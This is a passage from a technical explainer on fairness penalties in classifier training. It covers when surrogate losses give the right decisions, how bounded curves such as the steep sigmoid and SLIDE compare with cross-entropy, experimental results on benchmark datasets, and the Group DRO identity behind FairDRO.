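The opposite problem arises when a large network fits its training data almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the penalty has little effect, even if the model's accuracy still differs between groups on new data.

### When a surrogate penalty leads to the right decisions

These examples show that a surrogate penalty can mislead, but not that it always does. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* gives exact conditions under which minimising a surrogate objective leads to the same decisions as minimising the original one. It covers two classes and two groups, with fairness defined as either equal opportunity or demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions across groups). The conditions are simpler for demographic parity.

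The original objective has the form $R - \lambda G$. The first part is the cost of errors:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{missed positive}) + \alpha\,P(\text{false positive}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the relative cost of the two kinds of error, and $\alpha = 0.5$ makes them equally costly. The second part has the same form, but with the person's group in place of the true label:

$$G = (1-\pi)\,P(\text{negative decision, group 1}) + \pi\,P(\text{positive decision, group 2}),$$

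where $\pi$ is group 1's share of the population. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the groups' rates of positive decisions, then

$$G = \pi(1-\pi)\,(1 + r_2 - r_1).$$

Subtracting $\lambda G$ therefore penalises $r_1 - r_2$, the amount by which group 1's rate exceeds group 2's. If group 2's rate rises above group 1's, this difference becomes negative and the penalty becomes a reward, so the developer has to choose a $\lambda$ that leaves the two rates nearly equal.

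Now consider people who share the same features. Let $\eta$ be the chance that such a person's true label is positive, and $g$ the chance that the person belongs to group 1. The classifier does not see the group directly. The decision that minimises the original objective is positive when

$$D = (\eta - \alpha) - \lambda\,(g - \pi) > 0.$$

Without the penalty, the classifier accepts anyone whose $\eta$ is above $\alpha$. The penalty raises this cut-off for people whose features are more common in group 1 and lowers it for people whose features are more common in group 2.

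To train by gradient descent, the developer replaces each count with a smooth function of the score $t$, where a score above zero means a positive decision. Let $L_+(t)$ and $L_-(t)$ be the accuracy losses for true positives and true negatives, and let $M_1(t)$ and $M_2(t)$ replace the terms for groups 1 and 2 in $G$. The surrogate gives the right decisions if these slopes at a score of zero satisfy three conditions:

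$$L_+'(0) < L_-'(0),$$
$$L_+'(0) - L_-'(0) = M_1'(0) - M_2'(0),$$
$$\alpha L_+'(0) + (1-\alpha)L_-'(0) = \lambda\left[\pi M_1'(0) + (1-\pi)M_2'(0)\right].$$

The inequality means that raising a score must be better for accuracy when the true label is positive than when it is negative. The middle condition makes the accuracy term respond to the label as strongly as the fairness term responds to the group. Otherwise, training would in effect use a different $\lambda$ from the one the developer chose. The last condition requires the surrogate to be flat at a score of zero for people with $\eta = \alpha$ and $g = \pi$, for whom both decisions are equally good under the original objective.

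Combining the two equations gives the slope of the surrogate objective at zero as $\left[L_+'(0) - L_-'(0)\right] D$. The factor in brackets is negative, so the objective decreases to the right of zero when $D$ is positive and to the left when $D$ is negative. If the objective is convex in the score, its minimum lies on the side where it decreases, so the score ends up with the correct sign.

The paper checks these conditions for a method by Zafar and colleagues, which uses cross-entropy for accuracy and a linear function of the score for fairness. The fairness terms are $M_1(t) = -(1-\pi)t$ and $M_2(t) = \pi t$, which make the penalty proportional to the difference between the groups' average scores. When both kinds of error are weighted equally, the slopes of cross-entropy at zero are −0.5 for a true positive and +0.5 for a true negative. All three conditions hold, whatever the sizes of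 the groups.

This guarantee is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a linear surrogate could show no gap when the real gap was 25 points. Their example uses a given classifier, whose scores could be anything. The guarantee applies only to the classifier that minimises the whole objective, in which the cross-entropy term ties each score to a probability. A developer can therefore use the linear penalty to find good decisions, but cannot read the real gap from the penalty's value.

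The guarantee also has a quantitative form, like the one for average error. For Zafar's method,

$$\text{excess of the original objective} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{excess of the surrogate objective}},$$

where each excess is measured from the lowest value any classifier could achieve. If training brings the surrogate objective within 0.0002 of its minimum, the original objective is within 0.01 of its own. This "calibration inequality" is as strong as the earlier one for cross-entropy alone, because $R$ is half the error rate when $\alpha = 0.5$. It limits the excess of the combined objective, however, and does not say how large the gap between the groups will be.

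### How strong the penalty can be

The guarantee applies only if the surrogate objective has a minimum, and a strong penalty can remove it. Under Zafar's method, the model that minimises the objective gives each person a positive probability of

$$S = \eta - \lambda\,(g - \pi).$$

Suppose the groups are equally large and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying a loan, and their features suggest an 80% chance of belonging to group 1, the model outputs a probability of 0.45 and rejects the application. The output is no longer an accurate estimate of the chance of repayment, but it gives the decision that is best under the original objective.

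For someone with $\eta = 0.1$ and $g = 0.7$, $S$ is negative once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. No score corresponds to a negative probability, so the objective keeps falling as the score goes to minus infinity. This happens because a linear penalty pulls equally hard at every score, while the opposing pull from cross-entropy has a fixed maximum. To keep $S$ between 0 and 1 for everyone, $\lambda$ must stay below

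$$\lambda_{\max} = \min\left\{ \inf_{g > \pi} \frac{\eta}{g-\pi},\;\; \inf_{g < \pi} \frac{1-\eta}{\pi - g} \right\},$$

where each infimum (the greatest lower bound) runs over all the kinds of people in the population. The limit therefore depends on the data. If some people are almost certain to default and have features that are more common in group 1, it can be close to zero.

The limit on $\lambda$ also depends on the choice of losses. The exponential loss $e^{-t}$ grows faster than any linear penalty, so a training objective that uses it for accuracy always has a minimum, however large $\lambda$ is.

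### Tests on simulated and real data

The researchers first tested Zafar's method on simulated data, with $\lambda = 0.6$ and a calculated limit on $\lambda$ of 1.18. They varied $\alpha$, $\pi$ and $\lambda$ in the training objective one at a time and measured the excess of the original objective with 20,000 cases, repeating each setting 20 times. The excess was lowest at the values the theory prescribes, grew as the settings moved away from them, and rose steeply once $\lambda$ passed the limit. A second simulation, with the exponential loss and equal opportunity, also gave the lowest excess at the prescribed values.

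These simulations show that the theory works in favourable conditions. In the first, the model received the true values of $\eta$ and $g$ as inputs, so a simple linear formula could reproduce the ideal decision rule. The researchers also had to bound the features, because otherwise the limit on $\lambda$ would have been zero. A developer with real data knows neither $\eta$ nor $g$ and so cannot calculate the limit exactly.

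The real data were 150,000 consumer credit records, and the task was to predict serious delinquency within two years. The groups were borrowers under 25, who made up 1.4% of the data, and everyone else. The fairness measure was the gap between the groups in the share of delinquent borrowers the model identified. The researchers trained a support vector machine with a linear fairness penalty and weighted a missed delinquency four times as heavily as a false alarm. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, another convex surrogate.

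| $\lambda$ | Gap between age groups | Cost of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.7 points | 0.0401 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 points | 0.0399 |
| 2 | 48.9 points | higher |

A moderate penalty almost removed the gap without reducing overall accuracy, but a stronger one made the gap far larger than it had been with no penalty. The researchers attribute this increase to the hinge loss, which can offset the linear penalty only up to a fixed value of $\lambda$. Above that value, the scores keep moving in the direction that lowers the penalty. The penalty's fixed sign also contributes, because it keeps raising younger borrowers' scores after the gap has closed. Logistic regression, which uses cross-entropy for accuracy, followed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.5 points at $\lambda = 0.4$ and growing losses in accuracy at higher values.

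The 0.15-point gap is less precise than it looks. Only about 217 of the delinquent borrowers were under 25, so the measured rate for that group has a standard error of about 3 points. The researchers also chose the best $\lambda$ from the same results they used to measure the gap. Since the signed gap passes through zero as $\lambda$ increases, some value of $\lambda$ will make it look tiny. The fall from 12.7 points is probably real, but the remaining gap could be several points on new borrowers.

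### Cross-entropy in both terms

A developer might prefer to use cross-entropy for the fairness term as well, with $M_1(t) = \ln(1+e^{-t})$ and $M_2(t) = \ln(1+e^{t})$. This is the cross-entropy of guessing a person's group from the score. Its slopes at zero are −0.5 and +0.5, the same as those of the accuracy term, so the inequality and the middle condition hold. With equal error costs, the last condition becomes

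$$0 = \lambda\,\frac{1 - 2\pi}{2},$$

which is true only if $\pi = 0.5$. The guarantee therefore holds only when the two groups are equally large.

Suppose instead that group 1 makes up 90% of the population and $\lambda$ is 0.2. For a person whose features carry no information about group membership, $g$ is 0.9 and the fairness term should make no difference, so the cut-off for $\eta$ should be 0.5. The unweighted surrogate raises it to 0.58. The model then rejects such people even when they have a 55% chance of repaying, which adds errors without improving the fairness term in the original objective.

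*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager et al., 2018) describes a related problem in adversarial training. In this approach, a second model, the adversary, predicts people's group from the main model's internal representation of them, and the main model is trained to make this difficult. The adversary's success is meant to measure how much the representation differs between groups. In the paper's toy example, 95% of people belong to one group, and the representation is a single bit, which is 1 for 3% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one. An adversary trained on cross-entropy assigns everyone to the larger group, because that group is more likely for either value of the bit. Its predictions therefore show no difference between the groups, although the real difference is 37 percentage points.

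Both problems can be addressed by giving the groups equal influence. Madras and colleagues average the adversary's errors within each group before combining them, and use absolute error instead of cross-entropy. On census data, their version was more accurate than the cross-entropy version at low levels of unfairness, but its advantage was uneven elsewhere. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* keeps cross-entropy but multiplies group 1's loss by $1-\pi$ and group 2's by $\pi$. The paper proves that, with these weights and a small enough $\lambda$, the guarantee holds for groups of any size when the classifier can see each person's group.

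Jung and colleagues averaged cross-entropy separately within each combination of class and group, so group size does not explain their poor results. Their penalty also differs from the ones above in that it uses the size of the largest gap, regardless of which group is worse off.

### Which group is worse off?

A penalty on the cross-entropy gap between two groups can work if the developer knows in advance which group should have the lower loss. If group B is worse off and the first term gives the groups equal weight, the objective is

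$$\tfrac12 L_A + \tfrac12 L_B + \lambda\,(L_B - L_A) = \left(\tfrac12 - \lambda\right)L_A + \left(\tfrac12 + \lambda\right)L_B.$$

When $\lambda$ is below one half, both weights are positive, and the objective is ordinary cross-entropy with group B counted more heavily. The argument for average error still applies, so minimising this objective over all classifiers also minimises the same weighted sum of error rates. When $\lambda$ is above one half, group A's weight is negative. If the features identify members of group A well enough, the model can lower the objective without limit by becoming more and more confidently wrong about them.

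The sign of a penalty on the size of the gap depends on which group is worse off at that point in training. Cross-entropy can misidentify that group, as it does when one very confident error makes group A look worse than group B. The penalty also disappears when the two cross-entropies are equal, which for groups A and B happens when their accuracies still differ by 20 points.

More groups and classes make this harder. With four groups, any of 12 ordered pairs could be the groups with the highest and lowest error rates in a class, so the three age classes of UTKFace give 12³, or 1,728, combinations. Each combination gives a different set of weights, and the theory for a signed difference between two groups does not provide a way to find the right one.

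One recent result does cover many groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) considers the disparity of each subgroup, subtracts an allowance for sampling error and averages what remains over all the subgroups. It proves that a version with smoothed decisions differs from the original by at most

$$\varepsilon + \tau_s \ln 2 + 4L\tau \ln 2 + 2e^{-\delta/\tau}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$, $\tau_s$ and $\tau$ control the amount of smoothing, while $L$ and $\delta$ come from an assumption about how densely the scores cluster near the decision threshold. The difference shrinks to zero as the smoothing decreases. This bound holds for every model that meets the assumption, whereas the guarantees above hold only for the model that minimises the objective. But the bound applies to an average over subgroups, not to the largest gap, and it assumes exact population rates. According to the paper, the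 bound does not cover the loss used in its training, which relies on a different statistical threshold.

No general theorem shows that a cross-entropy penalty must fail. The three slope conditions are necessary for a guarantee that covers every combination of $\eta$ and $g$ around the decision boundary, but a particular dataset may not contain the combinations that lead to wrong decisions. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* gives an example with only two kinds of people, in which a pair of losses that breaks the conditions still leads to the right decision for both.

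## Can a better surrogate repair the penalty?

Cross-entropy is one of many smooth curves that can replace a count of decisions in a penalty. Some of its faults come from its shape, since it has no upper limit and keeps changing however far a score lies from the decision threshold. A curve closer to the step function follows the real gap better, but fewer people then contribute to its gradient.

Most of the studies below penalised the gap between groups' rates of positive decisions rather than the gap in accuracy, but the same surrogate curves can be used for both.

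### The curves

In the table, $t$ is a person's score, and a score above zero means a positive decision. Each curve replaces the step function that is 0 for $t \le 0$ and 1 for $t > 0$.

| Curve | Formula | Range | Where the gradient vanishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | $t$ | No limit either way | Nowhere |
| Hinge | $\max(t+1,\,0)$ | No upper limit | Below −1 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\ln(1+e^{t})$ | No upper limit | Fades far below 0 |
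| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-t})$ | 0 to 1 | Fades far from 0 on both sides |
| Steep sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-wt})$, $w>1$ | 0 to 1 | Fades on both sides, sooner as $w$ grows |
| Smoothed step | A ramp from −½ to ½ with rounded corners | Almost exactly 0 to 1 | Nearly flat outside the ramp |
| Hyperbolic tangent | $\tanh(c\max(0,t))$ | 0 to 1 | Below 0, and fades far above 0 |
| SLIDE | $t/\tau$ between 0 and $\tau$ | 0 to 1 | Below 0 and above $\tau$ |

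The linear curve is the oldest of these in wide use. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted classifiers that satisfy the 80% rule, but the rule is not convex and has no useful gradient. They limited the covariance between group membership and score instead:

$$\frac1n\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)\,t_i = \pi(1-\pi)\,(\bar t_1-\bar t_2),$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for members of group 2, $\pi$ is group 1's share of the population, and $\bar t_1$ and $\bar t_2$ are the groups' average scores. For a linear classifier this limit keeps the training problem convex. But halving all the classifier's parameters also halves the covariance, and that changes no decision at all.

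The smoothed step has the most complicated formula:

$$u = \tfrac12\left(t+\tfrac12+\sqrt{(t+\tfrac12)^2+\mu}\right), \qquad \phi(t) = 1-\tfrac12\left(1-u+\sqrt{(1-u)^2+\mu}\right).$$

A smaller $\mu$ makes the corners sharper.

To penalise a gap in errors, a developer can apply any of these curves to $-m$, where the margin $m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is positive when the model gives the true label a probability $p$ above one half. The log-sigmoid then becomes cross-entropy, and the sigmoid becomes $1-p$, the probability that the model gave to the wrong label. Groups A to D from the cross-entropy examples show how much the choice matters:

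| Curve | Gap between A and B | Gap between C and D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error count (the target) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.94 | 2.03 |
| Hinge | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Log-sigmoid (cross-entropy) | 0.003 | 0.37 |
| Sigmoid | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Smoothed step, sharp corners | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Steep sigmoid, $w = 8$ | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The ordinary sigmoid detects the gap between A and B, which cross-entropy misses, but it still shows a larger gap between C and D, even though the model makes the same number of errors on both. Only the two tightest curves rank the pairs correctly.

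### People far from the boundary

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* explains the failure of the unbounded curves by splitting the real gap in two. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the groups' rates of positive decisions, and $\bar\phi_1$ and $\bar\phi_2$ are their averages on the surrogate curve, then

$$r_1 - r_2 = (\bar\phi_1-\bar\phi_2) + R.$$

The remainder $R$ is the average difference between the step and the curve in group 1, minus the same average in group 2. A penalty reduces the surrogate gap in brackets but does not constrain $R$.

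People with extreme scores can make $R$ very large. Suppose a model accepts 30 of the 100 people in each of two groups. Everyone it accepts scores 1, except five people in group 1 who score 20. The real gap is zero, but the linear surrogate gap is 0.95. The model could close the surrogate gap by lowering the score of each of the other 95 people in group 1 by one point. It would then reject the 25 people in group 1 who had scored 1, creating a real gap of 25 percentage points. With a sigmoid, the five extreme scores would produce a surrogate gap of only 0.013.

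Such people are common in some datasets. The paper reports that, when logistic regression was trained on three datasets, the outliers in a box plot of the scores made up 7.61% of Adult, 5.12% of COMPAS and 0.82% of Bank Marketing, which records whether a bank's clients took up a term deposit. Nearly all the outliers received positive decisions, so they pull a group's average in one direction.

### A bound for steep curves

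A steep sigmoid limits the remainder. Suppose everyone's score is far enough from zero that the curve is within $\gamma$ of the step, and training has brought the surrogate gap down to at most $\varepsilon$. The curve undercounts each accepted person by at most $\gamma$ and overcounts each rejected person by at most $\gamma$. If group 1 has the higher rate, $R$ is therefore at most $\gamma r_1 + \gamma(1-r_2)$, which gives

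$$|r_1-r_2| \le \frac{\varepsilon+\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a surrogate gap of 2 points and $\gamma = 0.01$, the real gap can't exceed about 3 points.

The paper gives the bound as $\tfrac12\varepsilon+\gamma$. The factor of one half is a mistake, because as the curve approaches the step, $\gamma$ goes to zero and the surrogate gap becomes the real gap rather than twice it. The proof treats the curve as running from −1 to 1, but a sigmoid runs from 0 to 1. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* later restated the bound as $\varepsilon+\gamma$, which is correct except for a small term, $\gamma$ times the real gap.

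The bound holds only if everyone is some distance from the boundary. For $\gamma = 0.01$ and $w = 8$, every score must be at least 0.57 from zero. Each person closer than that can add up to half a person's weight to the error, so if 10% of each group is that close, the bound loosens by about 10 points. Steepening the curve therefore removes the problem caused by people far from the boundary but introduces a milder one caused by people close to it.

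The researchers compared the curves as penalties on a linear classifier and chose $w$ from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 based on fairness on validation data. The table gives the gap in positive decisions on test data, in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

| Curve in the penalty | Adult (sex) | Bank Marketing (age) | COMPAS (race) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 18.2 (83.8%) | 19.2 (91.0%) | 28.1 (66.6%) |
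| Linear | 6.0 (81.0%) | 3.7 (89.2%) | 3.9 (63.6%) |
| Log-sigmoid | 5.2 (80.8%) | 4.3 (89.4%) | 3.9 (62.9%) |
| Hinge | 5.1 (80.8%) | 3.5 (89.1%) | 3.3 (62.5%) |
| Sigmoid | 3.3 (80.2%) | 2.1 (88.9%) | 3.4 (62.9%) |
| Steep sigmoid | 2.9 (80.5%) | 1.4 (88.9%) | 3.0 (62.7%) |

Every curve, even the linear one, removed most of the gap. The steep sigmoid had the smallest gap on all three datasets, but only the Adult result is convincing. On Bank Marketing, the gap's standard deviation across runs was 3 to 4 points, larger than most of the average gaps. The COMPAS test set had about 1,320 defendants. If half the predictions are positive, a model with no true gap would still show one of about 2.2 points by chance, so no curve is likely to get far below 3.0 points.

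The paper also proposed the balanced surrogate, a correction that works with any curve. It multiplies one group's surrogate values by a factor, which is reset after each round of training to make the remainder zero. On Adult, this cut the linear curve's gap from 6.0 to 5.3 points and the hinge's from 5.1 to 4.2, but raised the steep sigmoid's from 2.9 to 3.7. The correction seems to help mainly when the remainder is large.

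### SLIDE and its guarantee

Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022), in *SLIDE*, had already proposed a bounded curve and asked whether a model trained with it meets a fairness limit as the amount of data grows. They call a method fairness-consistent if, for any small margin, the probability that the true gap exceeds the limit $\alpha$ by more than that margin goes to zero. Their theorem for groups says that with high probability

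$$\text{true gap} \le \alpha + O\!\left(\delta_n + M\tau_n + C_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training cases, $\delta_n$ is some slack in the limit during training, and $C_n$ measures how flexible the model is. The width $\tau_n$ of the ramp shrinks as $n$ grows. If the other terms also go to zero, the model meets the limit in the long run.

The term $M\tau_n$ is the weak point because $M$ depends on the trained model, and training can increase it. SLIDE miscounts only accepted people whose scores lie between 0 and $\tau$, and $M$ reflects how densely scores are concentrated there. A model could satisfy the surrogate limit by giving many members of the favoured group scores just above zero, where it accepts them but SLIDE counts them as almost rejected. Kim and colleagues therefore advise developers to estimate $M\tau$ after training and discard the model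 if the estimate exceeds 10% of the measured gap. The estimate stayed below that level on the datasets they tested.

They compared SLIDE with other curves at similar accuracy, using small neural networks. The gaps in positive decisions, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | SLIDE | Hinge | Linear | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Bank Marketing | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
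| Law (law students) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

SLIDE did best each time, but all the gaps are small. On Adult, with about 9,800 people in the test set and a fifth of predictions positive, a model with no true gap would still show one of about 0.7 points by chance. The practical difference between SLIDE and the hinge may therefore be slight.

SLIDE's gradient comes only from people who score between 0 and $\tau$. Kim and colleagues point out that this resembles a different fairness rule, one that compares the groups only among people near the boundary and ignores those with very high scores. A penalty on positive decisions can push narrowly accepted members of the favoured group below zero, but it does not directly raise the scores of rejected members of the other group. This one-sidedness would be an advantage if a developer applied SLIDE to errors, because the gradient would come from people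 the model gets narrowly wrong. The penalty could then correct those errors in the worse-served group without directly creating new ones in the better-served group.

### Hard constraints on a tight curve

The bound for steep curves assumes that the surrogate gap is small, but a penalty does not ensure this because the optimiser can increase the gap to improve accuracy. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* instead limited the gap with a hard constraint. At each step, its algorithm solves a small quadratic problem that approximates the loss and the constraints around the current parameters.

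The researchers asked for a minimum ratio between the groups' rates of positive decisions, as in the 80% rule, and measured the ratio the model achieved. The achieved ratio was close to the requested one with the smoothed step, but fell far short with the ordinary sigmoid. When they multiplied every score by 50 before applying either curve, the achieved ratios closely matched the requested ones for both.

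The sigmoid probably fails because the scores span too narrow a range. The networks output probabilities, so if the cut-off is 0.5, every score lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Over that range, the ordinary sigmoid only rises from 0.38 to 0.62. The ratio of two groups' averages therefore can't fall below 0.61, even if the model accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other, and the constraint has no effect unless the developer requires a ratio above 0.61. The smoothed step covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 on the same scores, and so does the sigmoid after multiplying the scores by 50.

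The surrogate did not match the real measure perfectly for every criterion. On Law, when the researchers constrained a second measure that they call equal impact, the surrogate placed the model exactly at the limit, while the real measure was within it by 0.17, so the error was on the safe side. A tight constraint can also produce a poor model. With both measures constrained at 0.8 on Adult, accuracy fell to 75.7%, barely above the 75.6% from predicting a low income for everyone.

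The smoothed step was also slow on Adult, where 500 passes through the data took 380 minutes on a laptop, compared with 149 minutes for the covariance constraint. The researchers consider the extra time worthwhile because a developer no longer has to tune the weight on a penalty. In their experiments, raising that weight did not always make the model fairer.

### Fewer people supply the gradient

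*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) proposed the hyperbolic tangent curve and noted that a larger $c$ brings it closer to the step but makes the gradient behave worse. Groups A to D show the extreme case. SLIDE with $\tau = 0.2$, applied to errors, measures both gaps exactly, as 0.20 and 0. But its gradient is zero, like the error count's, because none of the 40 people has a margin on the sloping part of the curve.

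A sigmoid loses its gradient gradually as it gets steeper. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed around the boundary with a standard deviation of 2. A person counts as contributing to the gradient if the sigmoid's slope at their score is at least a tenth of its maximum. The last column uses 11 people, about the number in each combination of class and group in FairDRO's batches for UTKFace.

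| Steepness $w$ | Steepest slope | Share of people contributing | Chance that none of 11 contributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 93% | Almost 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 35% | 1% |
| 16 | 4 | 9% | 35% |
| 50 | 12.5 | 3% | 72% |

As the sigmoid gets steeper, fewer people contribute to the gradient, but each of them contributes more. Once the sloped part of the curve is narrow compared with the spread of scores, the average slope over the population approaches $p(0)$, the density of scores at the boundary. This is the right value, because raising every score by a small amount $h$ moves a share of about $p(0)h$ of people across the boundary. In an infinite population, then, the rate of positive decisions has a useful gradient, and a steep sigmoid estimates it with little bias. But the average squared slope is about $w\,p(0)/6$, so the variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion to $w$.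 A developer who raises $w$ from 4 to 16 needs a batch at least four times as large to keep the gradient equally reliable.

This problem did not appear in the 2025 experiments at a scaling of 50, but the main experiments computed each gradient on the full training set. Adult's training set had 26,048 people, so even a very narrow band around the boundary would usually contain some of them. The models also met the constraints in additional runs with mini-batches, although these runs covered only two groups. A developer could start with a shallow curve and steepen it during training, but this would only delay the problem.

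### A cross-entropy loss for equal accuracy

Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2024), in *Fairly Accurate*, kept cross-entropy and changed how the penalty combines the groups. Their Group Accuracy Parity loss adds the squared difference between every pair of groups' cross-entropies to the overall loss:

$$L + \lambda\sum_{i<j}(L_i-L_j)^2.$$

Within each group, the cross-entropy weights the two labels so that they count equally. The matching measure is therefore balanced accuracy.

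The paper describes a "one-to-one correspondence" between this loss and the accuracy gap, so that minimising one minimises the other. This can't be true in general. If the two labels are equally common in each group, the penalty is about 0.00001 for groups A and B, whose error rates differ by 20 percentage points, but 0.135 for groups C and D, whose error rates are equal. The paper also acknowledges that cross-entropy and overall error do not correspond strictly.

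The loss nevertheless worked well in the paper's experiment, where the task was to detect which of seven ethnic groups a social media post is about. In one run, ordinary training left a gap of 21.9 points in balanced accuracy between the best- and worst-detected groups, and the new loss cut it to 5.5. Balanced accuracy rose from 65.0% to 79.0% for posts about Native Americans and fell from 86.9% to 83.9% for posts about Black people, while the average over the groups rose from 77.3% to 82.0%. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the gap was only 1.3 points with ordinary training and 0.5 with the new loss.

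This contrasts with the poor results that Jung and colleagues report for a cross-entropy penalty, but the two settings differ. Jung and colleagues penalised the largest gap, which involves only two groups at a time, while the pairwise sum gives every group some influence. The "groups" in the detection task are also seven separate outputs of one model. Every post in a batch helps to train all seven, and the model can improve its detection of one group without changing its decisions about another. Equalising cross-entropy narrowed an accuracy gap that was wide to begin with, so the experiment does not show that it would close a small one. Gupta and colleagues also did not compare their loss with a bounded curve.

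### The noise remains

Changing the surrogate does not add people to a mini-batch, so the gap measured on a small one can still be noisy. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* proves that the variance of the measured gap between two groups' rates is at most $\tfrac14(1/n_1+1/n_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people sampled from each group. This bound does not depend on the surrogate, and with 11 people in each group it allows a standard error of up to 21 points.

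A shallow curve reduces the noise somewhat, because it replaces zeros and ones with less extreme values. Suppose four groups all look like group C, with an error rate of 20%, and batches contain an average of 10.7 people from each, the figure for UTKFace. The true gap is zero on every curve, but the average gap in a batch is about 14 points with an ordinary sigmoid, 24 with a steep sigmoid at $w = 8$ and 25 with error counts. The steep sigmoid, which measures the gap more faithfully, is therefore almost as noisy as error counts.

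*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* proves that balanced mini-batches give an unbiased estimate of the signed difference between two groups' surrogate averages. The mini-batch estimate of a penalty on the size of that difference, such as the squared difference the paper uses, is still biased upwards.

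## How does a penalty on group differences become a choice of group weights?

A weighted sum of group losses has an unbiased gradient on small batches if the weights are fixed before the batch is drawn. FairDRO uses an algebraic identity to turn a penalty into such a sum. The average group loss plus a penalty on the spread of the group losses equals the largest weighted sum of those losses that any group weights within a set limit can produce. The model minimises this sum while a second player chooses the weights to maximise it. Researchers call this group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. FairDRO gives the second player a separate set of weights for each true class, so the algebra below covers one class at a time.

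### The identity, step by step

Write $L_a$ for the average loss of group $a$, $\bar L$ for the mean of the $m$ group losses, and

$$V = \frac1m\sum_a (L_a-\bar L)^2, \qquad s=\sqrt V$$

for their variance and standard deviation. The weights $q_a$ must sum to 1 and stay close to equal weights of $1/m$. The chi-square divergence measures how close they are:

$$D(q) = \frac1m\sum_a (m q_a-1)^2 = m\sum_a\left(q_a-\frac1m\right)^2.$$

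The second player may choose any weights with $D(q)\le\rho$. These weights form a ball around equal weights, and the developer sets its size through $\rho$. Nothing requires the weights to be positive. The identity is

$$\max_{D(q)\le\rho}\;\sum_a q_aL_a \;=\; \bar L+\sqrt{\rho V}.$$

To prove it, let $v_a = q_a - 1/m$ be the amount by which each weight departs from equality. These amounts sum to zero, and the limit on $D(q)$ means that $\sum_a v_a^2\le\rho/m$. Because they sum to zero, subtracting $\bar L$ from every loss does not change their weighted sum, so

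$$\sum_a q_aL_a = \bar L+\sum_a v_a(L_a-\bar L).$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality puts a ceiling on the last term:

$$\sum_a v_a(L_a-\bar L)\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_a v_a^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_a(L_a-\bar L)^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{m}}\,\sqrt{mV}=\sqrt{\rho V}.$$

The second player reaches this ceiling by making each $v_a$ proportional to $L_a-\bar L$ and going all the way to the edge of the ball. The best weights are therefore

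$$q_a^* = \frac1m\left(1+\sqrt\rho\;\frac{L_a-\bar L}{s}\right).$$

The fraction is the number of standard deviations by which a group's loss exceeds the mean. A group with an average loss keeps a weight of $1/m$, one with a higher loss gets more, and one with a lower loss gets less.

Jung and colleagues credit the identity to *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020), which sought models that keep working in settings absent from the training data, such as a new research centre. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) had already used the same argument with non-negative weights on individual training cases instead of groups. It built on work by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, who in 2009 proposed penalising the standard deviation of individual losses because a model's average loss is a less reliable guide to its future performance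 when its losses vary widely.

Penalties on the spread of group losses also appeared in fairness research before FairDRO. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, considered adding a multiple of the standard deviation of the group losses to the average loss. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, penalised the variance and calculated it separately within each true class. Both weighted groups by size, at least by default, so small groups have less effect on the penalty. If a group forming 1% of the population has an error rate 20 points above everyone else's, the standard deviation is 2 points when groups are weighted by size and 10 points when they are weighted equally, as in FairDRO. Jung and colleagues present their use of Group DRO separately within each class as new.

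### Two groups

Suppose two groups have error rates of 10% and 30%. The mean is 20% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, so the groups lie one standard deviation below and above the mean.

| $\rho$ | Weight on the 10% group | Weight on the 30% group | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 |

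Each sum equals $0.20+0.10\sqrt\rho$, as the identity requires. At $\rho=1$, only the worse-served group has nonzero weight. At $\rho=4$, the sum is higher than either group's error rate because the second player adds 1.5 times the higher rate and subtracts half the lower one.

With two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap, so the objective is the average error plus $\sqrt\rho/2$ times the gap. The weights are the same $\tfrac12-\lambda$ and $\tfrac12+\lambda$ as in the signed cross-entropy penalty, with $\lambda=\sqrt\rho/2$. Unlike that penalty, the maximisation identifies the worse-served group, so the developer does not have to know it in advance.

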